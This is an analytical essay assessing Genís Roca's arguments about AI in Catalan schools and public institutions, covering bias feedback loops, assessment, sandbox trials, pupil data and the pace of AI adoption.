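His first example was racist bias. Roca said that when people find it in an AI system, they are finding that society has been racist for centuries, because the system is trained on society's records. He is right about where much of the bias comes from, but a system that exposes bias can also spread it. Suppose that 60% of the people a company hired for a certain job were men. A program that has to predict the sex of the next recruit, and has no other information, will be right most often if it predicts "man" every time, so 60% in the records becomes 100% in the output. If the company then hires on the program's advice, its new records will be more lopsided than the old ones, and the next program will be trained on them.

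Developers can correct for this only if they notice it. The search rankings that Roca's foundation studies could create a similar loop, because fewer visits to Catalan pages make demand for Catalan look smaller.

Roca's second example was the demand that humans make the decisions. He said that staff in large organisations increasingly follow protocols they may not question, and that nobody is sure who designed them. A machine could follow them too, and people would hardly notice the difference. This is his best example, because a bank clerk who must refuse every applicant below a certain score protects them no better than a machine would. Requiring human decisions would achieve little unless the clerk could overrule the score. Still, an applicant's lawyer can read a written protocol and object to a particular clause. Nobody can read a large AI model in that way, so the applicant loses this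 means of objecting when a model replaces the protocol.

He similarly argued that people who complain about AI damaging creative work had long paid artists badly and bought their work "by weight", which made it easy to replace artists with a machine. Low pay is older than AI, but a client who used to pay an illustrator a little can now pay nothing. Díaz-Noci, of Pompeu Fabra University's communication department, describes a newer problem in the media, focusing on Catalonia. Media companies have used AI since 2014, but since ChatGPT they have been moving from their own tools to large language models, on which they increasingly depend. Media workers fear losing their jobs or having less secure ones, although Díaz-Noci also thinks AI could help with repetitive tasks.

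The last example concerned pupils who, with AI, can now solve a problem in one minute and produce an assignment in two. In Roca's view, this shows that schools had graded only results, and that they now need to watch how pupils work but do not know how to do so. A parent or older sibling could always write a pupil's homework, so grades were never reliable evidence of learning, but AI makes the same help available to everyone at any hour.

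Few studies can show how AI affects learning. *Is AI Good or Bad for Learning? The Answer Isn't So Simple* (Education Week, 2026) reported on a Stanford review of 1,686 papers, of which only 52, about 3%, could test cause and effect. Students generally learned more when AI gave them explanations or practice than when it did the work for them, though neither use helped consistently. This supports Roca's concern with how pupils work, but lends less support to his hope that AI will be the jolt that schools need.

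The problems in all four examples existed before AI, and AI can make them worse. Someone could therefore agree with Roca about where they came from and still want a school or a bank to hold back on AI until it has dealt with them.

### Why schools have not changed

Roca blamed almost everyone involved in education for letting the faults persist. He said the unions were no longer representative or had split representation between too many organisations, and the administration behaved like an employer when it should guarantee a basic service. He also said that families had spoiled their children and left even their upbringing to schools, and that too many university professors of education had not been in a primary or secondary classroom for decades.

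As a result, he argued, the institutions mostly discussed working conditions, and nobody had a good place to discuss how teaching should change. Even Rosa Sensat, the teachers' association that Mata helped to found, had become marginal. Small groups of teachers did the real innovation without money or recognition. They worked almost in secret, because regulations and bureaucracy could end projects that became too visible.

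He offered no evidence for any of these claims, and his remark about families is little more than a complaint. Events that autumn were consistent with parts of his argument. In September, 3CatInfo headlines reported a teachers' strike in Catalonia at the start of the school year and an unprecedented fall in Spain's results in PISA, the international tests of 15-year-olds. The fall in reading was equivalent to a year of school. Teachers could reply that their working conditions determine whether they have time to change how they teach, so the strike and the reform should be discussed together.

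Roca's claim that institutions "are not working" is also too broad. Catalonia scores 94 out of 100 for digital services to citizens, according to Cercle Tecnològic's *Informe Dècada Digital. Catalunya 2025*. The same administration can apparently be good at putting services online and still be poor at changing schools.

Roca has presided over the foundation that defends Catalan online, but he also criticised how the language was defended in schools. Schools in Catalonia teach mainly in Catalan, and Spanish courts have ordered more teaching in Spanish. Roca called the defence of Catalan necessary and the attacks on it unbearable, but he thought its defenders had responded by refusing any change to "the model", which included teaching methods as well as language. Anyone who proposed new methods risked giving opponents of Catalan an opening, so discussing the model became politically suspect.

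This is plausible, but his own list of failed reforms suggests that the language dispute was not the main obstacle. It did not stop schools from getting electronic whiteboards, laptops and tablets, or some of them from joining Escola Nova 21, a programme to renew teaching. By Roca's account, the technology failed because classrooms lacked sockets and coverage, schools left computing to whichever teacher they could saddle with it, and the policy changed with every new minister. PISA results also fell across Spain, where most regions have no comparable language model to protect, though a national figure cannot show whether Catalonia did worse.

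Roca said that for decades people had confused digitising education with handing out technology to pupils, and that they were now banning phones and restricting AI. He seems to regard the bans as another decision about equipment made without a purpose. But a phone ban can have a clear purpose, such as keeping pupils' attention on the lesson, so it may be better thought out than handing out laptops was.

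### Lessons from companies

Roca told the audience that he sees every day how carmakers, hospital managers, supermarkets, sports clubs and airlines are dealing with AI. The first lesson he drew for schools was that the problem had always been one of government, not technology. He used "government" to mean how people run an institution, and above all whether they have decided what they want to improve. A new tool changes how people work, so they need a reason to change. Roca said that institutions had almost never given them one.

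This is close to his 2016 demand that managers agree on a vision before they buy anything. A school might want an AI tutor to help weaker pupils catch up or to save teachers time on marking, and each aim would need different tools and different measures of success. The public sector faces the same choice. AOC reported that its AI chatbots had served more people, kept quality high and saved 96%. A manager still has to know which of those results matters most when they conflict.

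"Never" and "always" are too strong, though. In September 2026, Tost asked in *Observar l'observatori de la intel·ligència artificial* what it means to govern AI when the tools are made thousands of kilometres away and nobody outside the companies that make them knows exactly how they work. A head teacher may have an excellent objective for an AI tutor and still be unable to find out why it gives some pupils lower marks, or whether its maker changed it over the summer. Roca could answer that the school decides whether to use the tutor, for what, and when to stop. But the school needs information to decide well, and the maker has most of it.

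The second lesson was that change would be slow and expensive. Innovation needs risk and investment, and Roca said the education system could not tolerate the risk or afford the investment. He recommended the sandbox, which companies with serious responsibilities use to try things safely. In a sandbox, an organisation lets a team break a rule in one place for a limited time. The team has to explain its aim and get authorisation beforehand, and account for the results afterwards.

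A school could, for example, let two classes use AI for their essays for one term and mark each pupil on how they defend the text in conversation. Teachers who now innovate in secret would then have permission to do it openly. This trial would be more cautious than Roca's advice to companies. In a column from around the start of 2025, listed by Reletter, he wrote that companies had spent 2024 testing AI in low-risk processes and that it was time to take risks.

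The Stanford review points to a weakness in the proposal. A school that tries an AI tutor and reports that pupils liked it has met Roca's conditions, but its report would be another paper that cannot test cause and effect. The school would need a similar class without the tutor to learn whether it works, and preferably a random choice of which class gets it. Someone would also have to authorise the trial, and Roca's answer depends on the administration, which he had just accused of failing. A successful trial in one school changes little unless that administration spreads the results.

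### Personal attention and classification

Roca's third lesson was that people now expect personal attention everywhere. Sensors warn diabetics that their blood sugar may fall too low, the tax office sends people a draft of their return, and hotels remember who likes soft pillows. Yet at school, he complained, nobody can detect that his child has done no homework all week, or that other pupils have been bullying him for a month. He also warned that schools that used data carelessly would end up classifying pupils when they meant to personalise their education.

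Spotting the pattern in the homework example takes little technology. If teachers recorded missing homework in one shared list, somebody could see it in a minute. This supports his claim that the problem is one of government, since the school only has to decide who reads the list.

Bullying is harder to detect. In a hypothetical school of 500 pupils, ten are victims. A system that identifies nine of them, and wrongly flags one in ten of the other pupils, would produce 58 alerts, 49 of them false. Teachers would need time for 58 delicate conversations. If they treated the alerts as findings, they would wrongly label 49 children as victims, and perhaps others as bullies.

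The commercial examples also misrepresent what schools are for. Roca mentioned that Spotify can detect whether a listener prefers blues to jazz. It can succeed by offering more blues, whereas a school has to teach fractions to a child who dislikes them. Mistakes also matter more in schools than on Netflix, because a pupil whom a system marks as weak may get easier work, learn less and so confirm the prediction. This is the same loop as in the hiring example, and it supports Roca's warning more strongly than the examples that came before it.

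Schools would also need families to trust them with the data. Roca had told public managers in March 2025 that trust was the essential pillar for turning data and AI into effective public services, according to AOC's *Genís Roca's inaugural speech, the most highly rated by those attending CGD2025*. He wanted administrations to base decisions on data, put citizens at the centre of services and give their employees better tools. These aims can conflict, because data that helps a teacher notice a struggling child can also stay on the child's record for years. AOC's summary does not explain how he thought an administration should earn that trust.

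### How fast it is happening

If schools will change slowly, the pace of AI matters. In his June 2026 lecture to communication students at Universidad ORT Uruguay, Roca said that people were "misreading the pace" of events. He described three waves of technology: personal computing digitised internal work such as accounting, the internet changed how companies deal with customers, and AI now lets companies use data to anticipate what people need.

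He said companies are going through all three stages at once. They have largely finished with administration, are still organising their digital relations with customers, and are only starting on AI. This is more realistic than the dated periods he gave in 2016, in which one stage followed another. A company whose customer records sit in five incompatible systems cannot do much with AI until it has sorted them out.

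That helps explain why he told the students that the real competitive advantage would lie in managing data well. In 2016 he had said it lay in digital culture. The new answer addresses one weakness of the old one, because competitors cannot simply buy a company's own data. The two answers also overlap, since he was talking about an ability to manage data and still thought adoption depended on people as much as on technology.

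Roca worries about overestimation, but most people have underestimated the pace of AI itself. *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) reached this conclusion by scoring 18 months of forecasts. Benjamin Todd, who was more optimistic than most, had predicted that models would score 32% on FrontierMath, a test of difficult mathematics, by the end of 2026. They reached 94% by September.

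Roca did not dispute this. In a column from about the end of 2024, he had called it a certainty that technology "will be able to do everything", from medical diagnoses to novels. In Uruguay, he was talking about how long organisations take to use the technology available. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) take a similar position in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*. They expect capabilities to keep improving quickly, but argue that the pace of AI's effects will depend more on human and organisational change.

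The Catalan figures fit this view. Cercle Tecnològic said in its 2025 report that 13% of firms in Catalonia had adopted AI. Only 43% used cloud computing, which had been on the market for almost twenty years.

Todd's evidence on revenue is harder to reconcile with Roca's view, because it measures what customers pay. Superforecasters, people with a strong record of predictions, expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined annual revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026. By Todd's count, the two companies had reached $100 billion by July. Much of this revenue could come from a few firms that use AI heavily, while most firms use little or none. Even so, some adoption has been faster than experts expected.

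Schools show why an average pace can mislead. Pupils started using AI for homework without waiting for a strategy, a budget or a trained teacher. Roca's gradual approach suits a company that can choose when to begin, but a school has to respond to what its pupils already do. If it took three years to change its assessments, it could not trust the grades it gave in the meantime.

### Rules, jobs and foreign tools

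Roca has addressed dependence on foreign companies only indirectly. In "La tecnología tiene ideología" ("Technology has an ideology"), a column he wrote after Donald Trump won the American election in November 2024, he pointed out that Trump could now define the rules of the American technology industry, including whether to pursue the sources of false information on social networks. A Catalan school that uses American tools therefore depends partly on political decisions made in Washington, but Roca did not make this point in the school talk.

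Daviu (2026), in *La sobirania tecnològica catalana, a debat al Parlament*, interviewed Joan Abellà, the director of Roca's foundation, about Catalonia's control over its technology and data. The wider debate covered the Catalan police's use of AI, the American data company Palantir and "auditability", which means that outsiders can check how a system works, as the head teacher would need to do with the unexplained marks.

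Regulation was under discussion in Catalonia that autumn. Ortega (2026), in *Regular la IA, una utopia?*, reported the view of Aleix Valls, founder of We Artificial, that AI has no will of its own and that regulation should be flexible enough to keep up with it. Roca would probably agree, since he complained in 2018 that people talk about technology as if it had intentions, and a sandbox is a form of flexible regulation. But he did not say in the school talk or the reported lecture which uses of AI the law should forbid, or estimate how many jobs AI would replace.

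He did not discuss catastrophic risk on those occasions, though he may have done so in the column he wrote every weekday in 2025. His thesis does not easily account for it, because an AI system that killed people would create a problem rather than expose one. His first lesson is more applicable, since Coxon urged the companies that make the main AI tools to coordinate to prevent a disaster, and whether competitors can agree on that is a problem of government in Roca's sense.
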